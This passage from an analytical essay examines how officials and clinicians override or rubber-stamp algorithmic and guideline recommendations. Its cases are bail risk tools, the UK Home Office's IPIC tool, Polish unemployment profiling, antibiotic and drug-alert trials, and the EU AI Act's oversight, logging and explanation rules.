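The rate for everybody else is likely to be higher than the 25% among the 40, because the judge presumably picked the 40 who seemed safest. Narrowing the range by applying 25% to the others would therefore probably give too low an estimate, and nobody can tell from these records alone how much too low.

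The gap also means that the public can see an override fail only when the judge released somebody. If the judge detained somebody against a recommendation to release, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. A list of overrides with their known outcomes would therefore contain mistakes of leniency and none of severity, and a judge who read it might conclude that detaining is safer. A single bad outcome is also weak evidence that the judge was wrong, because releasing somebody at a 20% risk can be reasonable even though one in five such releases ends badly.

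A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. The Access to Justice Lab, a research centre at Harvard Law School, ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment and a local framework. Judges received the assessment in randomly chosen cases and decided the rest without it. The two groups of defendants should therefore have been alike on average, including in the share who would have offended if released.

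To see how this helps, imagine 100 defendants in each group. With the assessment, the judge releases 70, and 14 of them face new charges. Without it, the judge releases 60, and 11 face new charges. The assessment led to 10 more releases and 3 more people charged, so the rate among the additional people released is

(14 − 11) / (70 − 60) = 30%.

Ordinary court records do not contain this information about people whom the judge would otherwise have detained. The calculation assumes that the assessment never caused the judge to detain someone who would otherwise have been released. It also applies to the ten as a group, so it cannot show whether any particular override was right.

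The method works only if the assessment changes decisions, and in Dane County it hardly did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analysed preliminary data from the trial and found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. When the number of releases is nearly the same in both groups, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless. The finding is still a reason not to treat agreement with the score as evidence of its influence, because a judge and a formula that use the same criminal record will often reach the same conclusion, whether or not the judge looked at the score.

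### What the duty to explain changed

Far fewer people stayed in jail after New Jersey's reform. Anderson and colleagues estimate that 21.9% of people arrested on more serious charges would have remained in custody if earlier trends had continued. The actual figure was 7.3%.

This change should not be credited to the explanation rule, because the same law made several other reforms. It nearly abolished money bail, which courts set as an initial condition only three times in 2017. It also created a monitoring programme, allowed detention without bail and imposed deadlines for trials. Much of the change happened before a judge was involved, as police officers issued more summonses, which let people go home with a court date. Summonses account for the vast majority of releases without conditions, and officers who issue them have no duty to explain. Anderson and colleagues add that changes to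 policing in Newark around the same time may have contributed.

Neither reform shows whether having to write a reason made judges think harder or override less. New Jersey introduced the duty to give reasons together with its new assessment, and Kentucky changed its default when it began requiring reasons. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require comparing judges who use the same tool with and without the duty.

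The effect on appeals is easier to establish. New Jersey's higher courts could examine judges' explanations, and a missing explanation was enough for them to send a case back. Kentucky's judges also had to give reasons, but if Criminal Legal News is right, nobody was checking them. That may be why the duty to explain is clearly visible in New Jersey's case law but did so little to preserve the new default in Kentucky.

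## Officials who must justify only disagreement in the UK and Poland

New Jersey judges who detain somebody must give written reasons even if they follow the recommendation. By contrast, UK Home Office officials using an immigration tool can reportedly accept a proposed enforcement action without explanation but must explain a refusal. Polish employment offices had a comparable procedure from 2014 to 2019, and researchers there reported that clerks very rarely departed from the computer's choice. Rubber-stamping could explain the low rate, but so could other factors.

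### What the Home Office tool recommends

According to Eastern Eye, the tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), has been in use since 2019–20 and suggests actions for both adult and child migrants. Most of the Home Office's account of how it works appears in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over access to the tool's documents. A "business rule" selects records that meet certain conditions and recommends the next immigration action to consider. Managers can narrow these results to suit operational priorities, and staff receive the results in order of priority.

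Campaigners and journalists call IPIC an AI tool. The Home Office says that it is not trained and does no profiling, so it sounds closer to New Jersey's decision framework than to a language model. If the rules are fixed, running them again on the same record should give the same result, so an official cannot get a preferred answer by rerunning them. A manager can still change which people come up for action by changing the filters, without any official having to reject a recommendation.

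The scope of the recommendations is disputed. *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, reports that the training materials mention cases involving the EU Settlement Scheme (under which EU citizens already living in the UK could apply to stay after Brexit), immigration bail conditions, and "returns", which include deportations. The Home Office denies using IPIC for decisions on applications to enter or remain, removal directions, or bail and its conditions. It says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next.

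Both accounts could be accurate, because recommending a review of somebody's bail conditions is different from recommending tighter ones. But if a review usually ends in tighter conditions, choosing whom to review is already an important decision. The Home Office also said that the list of decisions it had been asked about did not cover all immigration casework, so its denials do not rule out other uses of the tool.

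An official can reject a recommendation that should not be on the list, but has nothing to reject if IPIC ranks an urgent case so low that nobody reaches it. A count of rejections would therefore leave out the people IPIC ranked too low.

### Accepting and rejecting

Officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes about their reasons, while those who accept one don't have to explain, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service that relays the Guardian's reporting on the training documents. Privacy International describes the same difference and adds that officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one.

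The second difference is harder to interpret. A longer period for reversing a rejection might make officials feel safer rejecting. But it also means that an official can still change a rejection to an acceptance after the deadline for withdrawing an acceptance has passed. Someone the tool has wrongly singled out would benefit more from a long period in which the official can withdraw an acceptance.

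Privacy International thinks that requiring officials to justify only disagreement pushes them towards accepting recommendations. It argues that little stops staff with backlogs and demanding targets from approving recommendations simply because that is less work than examining them critically.

The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also says that a caseworker always makes the final decision, and that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

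Without acceptance targets, officials have one fewer reason to agree with the tool, but they still face the pressure Privacy International describes, which comes from the number of cases. An official who has to clear fifty files by the end of the day has a reason to accept the recommendation, because that is quicker, even if nobody counts how often they do so.

The extra step in the casework system could be a safeguard if it makes someone look at the file again, but it adds little judgement if the same official just copies the accepted action from one screen to another. It could also make the log misleading. The Home Office's description does not rule out that an official who has doubts but no time to write an explanation might click "accept" and then never enter the action. IPIC would record agreement, and only a comparison with the casework system would show that the official had in effect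 overridden the recommendation.

Asking staff why they reject recommendations is useful because their answers can show which business rule is misfiring. But IPIC proposes enforcement, so the official who spares somebody an intervention has to write the explanation. New Jersey's rule on detention does the opposite. A later enforcement decision may need separate reasons under other procedures, but officials would give these only after the tool had selected the person.

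Wrong data makes the official's check more important. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which people were listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. It also reports that IPIC uses details of people's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and location data from GPS tags. An official who knows the person may notice that a record belongs to somebody else, but one who checks the recommendation against the same faulty record will find no discrepancy. Allegheny County's call workers, by contrast, could compare the score with the call.

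### The dispute over the documents

The public learned about these procedures slowly. In October 2023 someone, apparently acting for Privacy International, asked the Home Office for its training materials and for the information caseworkers see with a recommendation. The Home Office refused both requests. The requester complained to the regulator in May 2024, and on 1 October the Home Office released user guides with parts blacked out.

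On 11 November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the Home Office could keep the remaining passages secret. British law lets an authority withhold information if publishing it would be likely to harm immigration control and the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The Home Office argued that people could use details of how it ranks cases to keep their own at the bottom of the list.

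The requester answered that to manipulate the tool, a migrant would need to know not only what it recommends but also how much weight each factor carries, and be able to control those factors. This argument seems right about the bare list of possible recommendations. It is less persuasive about the filters and the obstacles to removal that caseworkers consider, which the Home Office also wanted to withhold. The regulator had read the blacked-out passages and sided with the Home Office.

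The notice also accepts the Home Office's account of human review, citing the user guides as evidence. These guides describe what staff are supposed to do, so they cannot show how often staff reject a recommendation or how long they spend on one before accepting it. Privacy International's analysis of the disclosed documents gives no rejection rate either.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International (2025) challenged the adequacy of the review in a formal complaint to the same regulator under data protection law. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Privacy International argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they cannot challenge the tools because they are not properly informed about them. Computer Weekly reports that the submission is 94 pages long and that the Home Office could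 be banned from using the algorithms unlawfully. The 2024 ruling does not settle this complaint because it decided only what the Home Office had to disclose.

Migrants lack information and may never learn that there was a recommendation to question, which also limits what a caseworker's explanation can achieve.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland began profiling unemployed people in May 2014. A clerk at the local labour office interviewed each person and entered the answers in a computer. The 24 questions included the person's age, education, skills and length of unemployment, why they had registered and what they had done to find work. The computer calculated the person's "distance from the labour market" and their readiness to enter or return to it, then used both to assign one of three profiles.

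| Profile | Who it was meant for | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|
| I | People ready to start work | Mainly job offers |
| II | People who needed support to find work | The widest range, including training, internships and subsidised jobs |
| III | People furthest from work | A few special programmes and sheltered forms of employment |

About two-thirds of the unemployed were in profile II, a third in profile III and a few per cent in profile I. Not every office ran the programmes meant for profile III, so some people in that group were offered almost nothing.

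Because the law tied the help to the profile, a clerk could not make an exception. If a woman in profile III would clearly benefit from a bookkeeping course, the clerk first had to move her to profile II. The clerk could do this after seeing the computer's result, but reportedly had to record a justification for changing the profile and not for confirming it. The unemployed person learned the profile but not the score behind it, and had no formal appeal.

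*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, states that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. This is a percentage of all the profiles the system assigned, not only those that clerks thought were wrong. The figure comes from the system's early period, when clerks were still getting used to it, so it may not hold for later years.

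According to the research, clerks rarely intervened because they had little time to consider each result, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and tended to see the computer's choice as objective.

The system ended for a different reason. Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018, the Tribunal held that they were partly unconstitutional because Parliament had left important parts of the profiling to a ministerial regulation instead of setting them out in a statute. The Tribunal did not decide whether a computer may sort unemployed people or whether the clerks' review was genuine. Parliament could have passed a new statute with the same questionnaire, but Poland abolished profiling in 2019.

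### What an override rate of 0.58% can mean

A clerk corrects a wrong profile only after noticing the mistake and deciding to act on it. If clerks never changed a correct profile, the override rate would be

P(profile is wrong) × P(clerk notices | wrong) × P(clerk changes it | noticed).

The Polish figure is the product of the computer's error rate and the share of its errors that clerks corrected, and it doesn't show either one separately. If the computer was wrong in 1% of cases, clerks corrected 58% of its mistakes, which would be a respectable result. If it was wrong in 10% of cases, they corrected about 6%. These shares would be smaller if some of the overrides changed profiles that were already correct.

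Accurate advice could therefore explain why clerks objected so rarely, but only if the computer was very accurate. If clerks corrected at least half of its mistakes, it was wrong in no more than about 1.2% of cases. That seems unlikely for a tool that judged people's motivation from a short interview. Even a good questionnaire would put many people close to the line between profiles II and III, where two sensible clerks might disagree. Clerks who felt free to use their own judgement would probably have objected to more than one profile in 170.

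It is also hard to establish which profiles were wrong. If someone in profile III is still unemployed a year later, the computer may have assessed them correctly, or they may have stayed unemployed because the profile ruled out a training course. Bail courts have a similar problem with the people they detain. An office could get better evidence by having experienced clerks assess a random sample of people without seeing the computer's result. Frequent disagreement would be evidence that more than a few profiles needed correcting, though it would not prove the clerks right.

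A mistake might survive because clerks lack time or because they fear their supervisors. A clerk who has no time may rubber-stamp a profile without noticing that it is wrong. A clerk who is afraid may conclude that the profile is wrong but confirm it anyway. The record looks the same in both cases. More training on the system's weaknesses could help the first clerk, but would do little for the second, who already knows that the result is wrong.

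The clerks' own accounts are better evidence here than the override rate because they suggest that some agreement was reluctant or hurried. They do not show how often each reason mattered, and people may find it easier to tell a researcher that they were short of time than that they trusted the computer too much. Comparing offices would help separate lack of time from fear, which a single national override rate cannot do. If overrides became more common when clerks had fewer clients, time was probably part of the problem. If they became more common when supervisors stopped seeing who had made each change, fear is the likelier cause.

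Having to write a justification adds to both pressures, because it takes time and leaves a text that a supervisor can criticise. Nobody can say how much this requirement lowers the rate, because there is no comparable figure for Polish clerks who could change a profile without giving a reason.

The remaining explanation is that clients and clerks could influence the answers before the computer produced a result. Unemployed people could learn from one another which answers led to profile II. A clerk who thought that somebody needed training could also phrase a question helpfully, or hint that "I would take any job" was a better answer than "I would prefer to work near home". The computer would then recommend the profile that the client or the clerk wanted, and there would be nothing to override.

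What a low override rate means depends on who did the coaching. If clients prepared their answers and the clerk suspected nothing, the profiles became less reliable and the clerk's review did not help. If clerks steered the answers, they were using their judgement a great deal, but the record did not show it. A low override rate would then reflect hidden human influence, almost the opposite of rubber-stamping. An official who rewrites a language model's prompt to get the desired recommendation leaves the same kind of record.

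Data could reveal some of this. If many people scored just inside profile II and hardly anyone just outside it, somebody was probably aiming for that result. A log of changed answers would show whether clerks went back to a question after seeing the profile. Neither would reveal a hint the clerk gave before typing the first answer.

| Explanation of few overrides | Did the clerk judge the case independently? | Evidence that would help to identify it |
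|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | Perhaps | Assessments by clerks who have not seen the computer's result |
| Clerks lacked time | Usually not | Override rates in offices with lighter and heavier caseloads |
| Clerks feared supervisors | Often yes | Override rates with and without supervisors seeing who made the change |
| Clients prepared their answers | Perhaps | Scores bunched just inside a profile, with no changed answers |
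| Clerks steered the answers | Yes | Answers changed after the result appeared |

The available Polish evidence suggests that accurate advice is unlikely to explain all of the low rate of changes, and the clerks' reasons make it quite likely that some profiles were rubber-stamped. The evidence cannot show how much each explanation contributed to the 99.42% of profiles left unchanged.

For IPIC, even the starting figure is missing. The Home Office says it checks the tool's data and business rules every year by drawing a random sample from a feature or rule. This may reveal faults in the tool, but as described it does not test whether officials catch them. The Home Office could test this by having a second caseworker reassess a sample of cases in which officials accepted the recommendation, working from the original files without knowing what IPIC proposed or what the first official decided.

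## A medical trial of written justifications

The Polish and American reforms had no comparison group without a duty to give reasons, but a medical trial did. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of requiring clinicians who prescribe an antibiotic against a guideline to write a reason that colleagues can read. The recommendation came from the guideline, not an AI system, and patient records are not public. But the requirement was a one-sided explanation rule, and the researchers assigned it at random.

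### How the prompt worked

The trial covered colds and similar infections, acute bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause the vast majority of these illnesses in adults, and antibiotics do not work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Efforts to educate doctors had reduced prescribing only modestly. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), suggests that many clinicians already know the guideline, in which case repeating it will not help much.

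The researchers enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomised whole practices rather than individuals, so that colleagues in the same building would not be working under different rules. All the clinicians received some education on the guideline. For 18 months, each practice also had none, one, two or all three of the following interventions:

- Suggested alternatives: the software listed treatments other than antibiotics.
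- Peer comparison: clinicians received regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed least. Those outside the best tenth read "You are not a top performer" in the subject line.
- Accountable justification: the software asked for a written reason.

The accountable justification prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered one of the relevant diagnoses. It briefly stated the guideline's recommendation and provided an empty text box, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. It warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything, and no note appeared.

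Clinicians could still prescribe without giving a reason, but the omission would be visible. The software did not show the prompt for patients with certain other conditions, because the guideline was less likely to suit them. This excluded many of the cases in which a clinician would have had good reason to depart from the guideline.

Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to remind clinicians that the guideline advises against the prescription, expose their decision to colleagues' judgement, and make not prescribing the easier option. The trial cannot separate these effects because they all came with the same prompt. This matters for a public record, which could expose an official's reasons to outsiders without adding a reminder or much extra work.

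### Prescribing before and after

Prescribing fell sharply in every group, including the control practices, where clinicians received only the education.

| Group | Visits with an antibiotic, start | Visits with an antibiotic, month 18 | Extra reduction compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
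| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |

The effect of the justification prompt is the fall in that group minus the fall that happened without it:

(23.2 − 5.2) − (24.1 − 13.1) = 7.0 percentage points.

A hospital that introduced the prompt everywhere and compared prescribing before and after would have credited it with all 18 points. About 11 would probably have occurred without the prompt, because of the education, a general trend, or the clinicians' knowledge that researchers were watching. The estimate also adjusts for earlier trends and for the other interventions that some practices received. The confidence interval is fairly wide, so the true effect could be as small as three points, but the data are hard to reconcile with no effect.

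Meeker and colleagues counted a prescription as inappropriate if it did not follow the guideline, so their main result measures how often clinicians overrode the guideline. The prompt reduced that rate, which was an improvement because the guideline was usually right about these patients. The result does not show that clinicians wrote good reasons, or that those who still prescribed had better grounds than those who stopped.

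The software also reacted only to the recorded diagnosis, so a clinician who entered a bacterial infection instead of bronchitis might have avoided both the prompt and the researchers' count. The number of counted visits rose from 14,753 before the trial to 16,959 during it, so clinicians did not generally stop recording these diagnoses. But this total covers all the groups and could hide a small shift in some of them. Polish clerks who steered a client's answers would have avoided an override similarly.

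### After the prompt disappeared

The researchers then ended the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, according to CIDRAP's news report *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial, presumably because the researchers fitted a new statistical model.

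The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives the change as 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 8.8). After a year without the prompt, the justification group no longer did significantly better than the control group.

Clinicians seem to have responded to the prompt itself, perhaps because writing a reason took effort or because colleagues could see the text. They evidently did not form a lasting habit. If writing reasons had convinced them that these prescriptions were unwise, they would probably have kept prescribing less after the prompt stopped appearing.

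The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with prescribing in that group rising only from 4.8% to 6.3% and staying significantly below the control group. CIDRAP quotes the researchers as suggesting that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the software prompts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. Peer comparison did not require written reasons, but it did need a standard for good decisions, which the guideline provided. An office that ranked its staff by how rarely they overrode an AI system would reward them for agreeing with it, whether or not it was right.

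Jason Doctor, one of the researchers, told Healio that organisations should leave such prompts in place because they cost little. The trial lasted only 18 months, though, so it is unclear whether clinicians would still take the prompt seriously after five years.

### A similar trial with opioids

A later trial came closer to isolating the effect of requiring a written reason. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied opioid prescriptions for acute pain at 48 American practices. Clinicians in every group, including the control group, saw an alert with prescribing advice when they ordered an opioid for a patient who had not had one in the past year. The justification group differed from the control group only in that its clinicians also had to type a reason.

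The odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower with the justification requirement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or none. Clinicians prescribed opioids to only 3.1% of the 22,616 patients, whereas the researchers had planned for about 20%, so there was little prescribing to prevent. The prompt was also weaker than the one for antibiotics, because the committees in charge of the health systems' software had asked that it not put a note in the record when a clinician left the reason blank.

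Kraemer and colleagues also tested comparison emails and report 40% lower odds of a prescription, a statistically significant difference. However, the odds were already 40% lower in the months before they sent any emails. The practices may have differed from the start, but the researchers lacked the accurate pre-trial data to check. This result therefore adds little to the case for peer comparison.

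Evidence from other trials is somewhat more favourable. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in children, concludes that interventions with accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other kinds. The review groups accountability with feedback, so it cannot show how much a written reason contributes.

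### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

Much more evidence about stated reasons comes from drug-safety alerts. When a doctor orders a medicine on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and may show a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, often after choosing a reason from a menu or typing one.

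Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Even for "very severe" drug interactions, prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

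Polish clerks reportedly had to justify changing a profile and changed about one in 170, while many doctors who are asked for a reason override nine alerts in ten. Requiring an explanation evidently does not determine the override rate by itself. The rate also depends on how often people think the advice is wrong and how much work it takes to give an acceptable reason.

In two Saudi hospitals, justifying an override took almost no work. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides, or 95.2% of all alerts. Doctors had to choose an entry from a menu. In 43% of cases they chose "physician approved override", and in another 38% the entry stated that no reason had been selected. Four out of five entries therefore recorded only that the doctor had overridden the alert. Doctors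 typed a reason in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those texts were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Yet most of the decisions seem to have been sound. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. That figure is only a rough guide to the full 4.2 million, because warnings about duplicate medicines made up 80% of the total but the sample included similar numbers of most kinds of alert. For warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, the pharmacists judged only 43% of the overrides appropriate. Someone who read only the stated reasons could not have told which overrides were appropriate.

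A bad decision can also come with a sensible-sounding reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (43.9%). Doctors chose "other" 98 times but added an explanation only 18 times.

"Will monitor" is a promise about what the doctor will do next, and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed the monitoring took place. A reviewer could often check this, for example by looking for a later blood test. A reason can also be true but inadequate. In one case they describe, the stated reason for overriding a warning about the antibiotic vancomycin was that the patient had taken it before without a reaction, but the patient then developed a rash.

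The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed rated whether each override was appropriate, which depends on both the stated reason and the patient's condition. The review does not give an overall figure for how often stated reasons are true. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so the variation probably comes more from differences in alert types, hospitals and study criteria than from careless rating.

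### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when doctors gradually respond less to a type of warning after seeing it repeatedly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* adds that fatigue from one type of alert can make doctors less responsive to others. A doctor who has dismissed twenty pointless warnings about duplicate medicines may also dismiss one about a dangerous allergy.

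In the Saudi hospitals, a doctor who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could issue a pointless warning by treating each additional tablet as a duplicate. For inpatients, it produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered.

Overriding most of these alerts is reasonable, but the habit is dangerous when an important one appears. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues cite, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. They recommend raising the threshold for showing alerts and interrupting the doctor only for serious risks.

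The antibiotic prompt appeared much less often than drug alerts do. Clinicians in that trial averaged fewer than four of the counted visits a month, and even at the start they prescribed antibiotics in less than a quarter of them, so a typical clinician would have seen the prompt for these diagnoses about once a month. The prompt also asked for free text that colleagues could read. These differences may explain why it changed behaviour while doctors click through drug alerts, although nobody has compared the two designs directly. An official who processes fifty AI recommendations a day and often disagrees is closer to the hospital doctor, and may soon enter meaningless text such as "CCCC" too.

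### When fewer overrides are an improvement

The antibiotic trial is good evidence that asking for a reason can push people towards the recommended option. Whether this helps depends on the overrides it prevents. If a share *a* of them would have been correct, and all mistakes are equally serious, each prevented override changes the expected number of mistakes by

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

The rule reduces mistakes if fewer than half of the overrides it prevents would have been correct. That was probably true by a wide margin for antibiotics prescribed against viral infections. If a rule had prevented 100 overrides like those in the Saudi sample, it would have avoided about 21 mistakes and caused about 79.

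This calculation assumes that the rule prevents good and bad overrides equally. It may well be better at preventing bad ones, because a doctor who knows that a patient has safely taken a combination of medicines for years can write that down in seconds, while one acting on a vague feeling may abandon the override. But busy or junior staff may abandon an override even when they are right. The clinicians in the trial were accountable only for departing from the guideline, whereas people in the experiments by Skitka and colleagues made fewer errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of all their decisions.

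The order of events also differed. In the antibiotic trial, the prompt appeared after clinicians had examined the patient and chosen a treatment. An official who sees an AI system's recommendation before making a judgment may already be inclined to agree with it, and a rule that discourages overrides would strengthen that inclination.

Trials with AI-based prompts may eventually provide more direct evidence. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a randomised trial that combines machine-learning predictions of overdose risk with prompts to clinicians. An office considering an explanation rule for its own AI system could start with a smaller check by asking independent reviewers to judge a sample of past overrides without seeing who made them. If most of those overrides were correct,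 a rule that makes them rarer is likely to do harm.

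## What the law requires to be recorded

AI rules in the EU, Canada, the UK and the US often require that a person be able to override a machine, but they rarely require anyone to record that it happened. None of the main rules appears to require public bodies to publish individual overrides. Some older rules require decision-makers to explain publicly when they reject a recommendation, but those recommendations come from human advisers.

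A law can require the power to override AI recommendations, a log of overrides, an explanation of the decision, or publication of any of these. An authority can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it can let officials override recommendations but keep no record of who did so.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, policing and migration, and Annex I lists laws on products in which AI can affect safety. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys software to assess benefit claims, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

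A city still has these duties when a person makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Many systems that recommend decisions fall outside the high-risk category. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, seems to treat tools that assess applications for public permits or licences as examples of systems that are not high-risk. The grants board's system may well not be high-risk either. Tools for shareholder votes or blockchain referendums also do not appear to be on the Annex III list.

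### The power to override and awareness of bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output correctly and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

Article 14 names automation bias. Providers must supply the system to deployers in a form that lets overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, particularly if it recommends decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Even if the provider puts a warning on the screen, the deployer decides how much time an official has for each file.

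The analysis also suggests that a duty of awareness may be hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that an official was unaware of a bias while reading a recommendation. Records of how often officials caught wrong outputs would be better evidence, but Article 14 does not require them. The Omnibus has meanwhile softened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

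Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Whether an override is an event to log

The Act's record-keeping rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Article 12 does not state whether a human override is such an event.

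One can reasonably argue that it is. If officials suddenly reject half of a system's recommendations, something may have gone wrong with the system, and a deployer monitoring it would want to know.

The rest of Article 12 makes this reading harder to defend. For remote biometric identification systems, it sets minimum contents for the log, including the identity of the people who verified the result. The legislators evidently considered recording the human part of a decision, but expressly required it only for these systems.

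An automatic log may also miss the override if officials record their actions in a different system. Home Office caseworkers, for example, accept or reject a recommendation in IPIC but enter the action in a separate casework system. An AI system with a similar arrangement could log every recommendation and still have no record of what the official did.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Its proposed log would also record when authority passes between them, when a person exercises oversight, and who owns the final decision. This would be a better record, but the wording of Article 12 does not seem to require it. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over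 wrong advice from an airline's chatbot, so it does not show how the log would work in a busy office.

### How long the logs last

Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the one for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short, and other laws can change it.

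Six months of logs would not have been enough for the Allegheny County study, which covered three years of reports and relied on stored inputs and scores. An authority that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows could not repeat that study if it found a similar fault a year later.

Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers that use a system to help make decisions about people must tell those people so. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems. A claimant may therefore learn that a system was used, but neither the notice nor the registration has to include what it recommended or whether the official agreed.

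When police use AI to search recorded material for a suspect's face, the Act requires them to document each use in the police file, show that record to regulators on request and submit annual reports. This is the closest the Act comes to a record of individual uses, but it is a record for the authorities, and the police can leave out sensitive operational details.

### The right to an explanation

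Someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation as well as notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main points. The right covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

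An honest account of the system's role would presumably include whether the official followed its recommendation. But Article 86 applies to decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output", and it is unclear whether a decision that overrides the output qualifies.

Suppose a system recommends approving a claim for housing support, but an official refuses the claim. The city could argue that Article 86 does not apply because the official based the refusal on their own reading of the file. The claimant could reply that the official had seen the recommendation and decided in response to it. If the city's argument is correct, the claimant has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though they lost the support because of the override. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

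According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right in Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right. The GDPR's version mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 should matter most when a person also takes part.

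A case can fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even when a human formally makes the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself if lenders drew strongly on it. To show that its staff do not simply follow the score, a lender would need some evidence of when they depart from it. The GDPR may therefore give organisations a reason to log overrides, even though the AI Act does not expressly require them to.

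### When the EU rules apply

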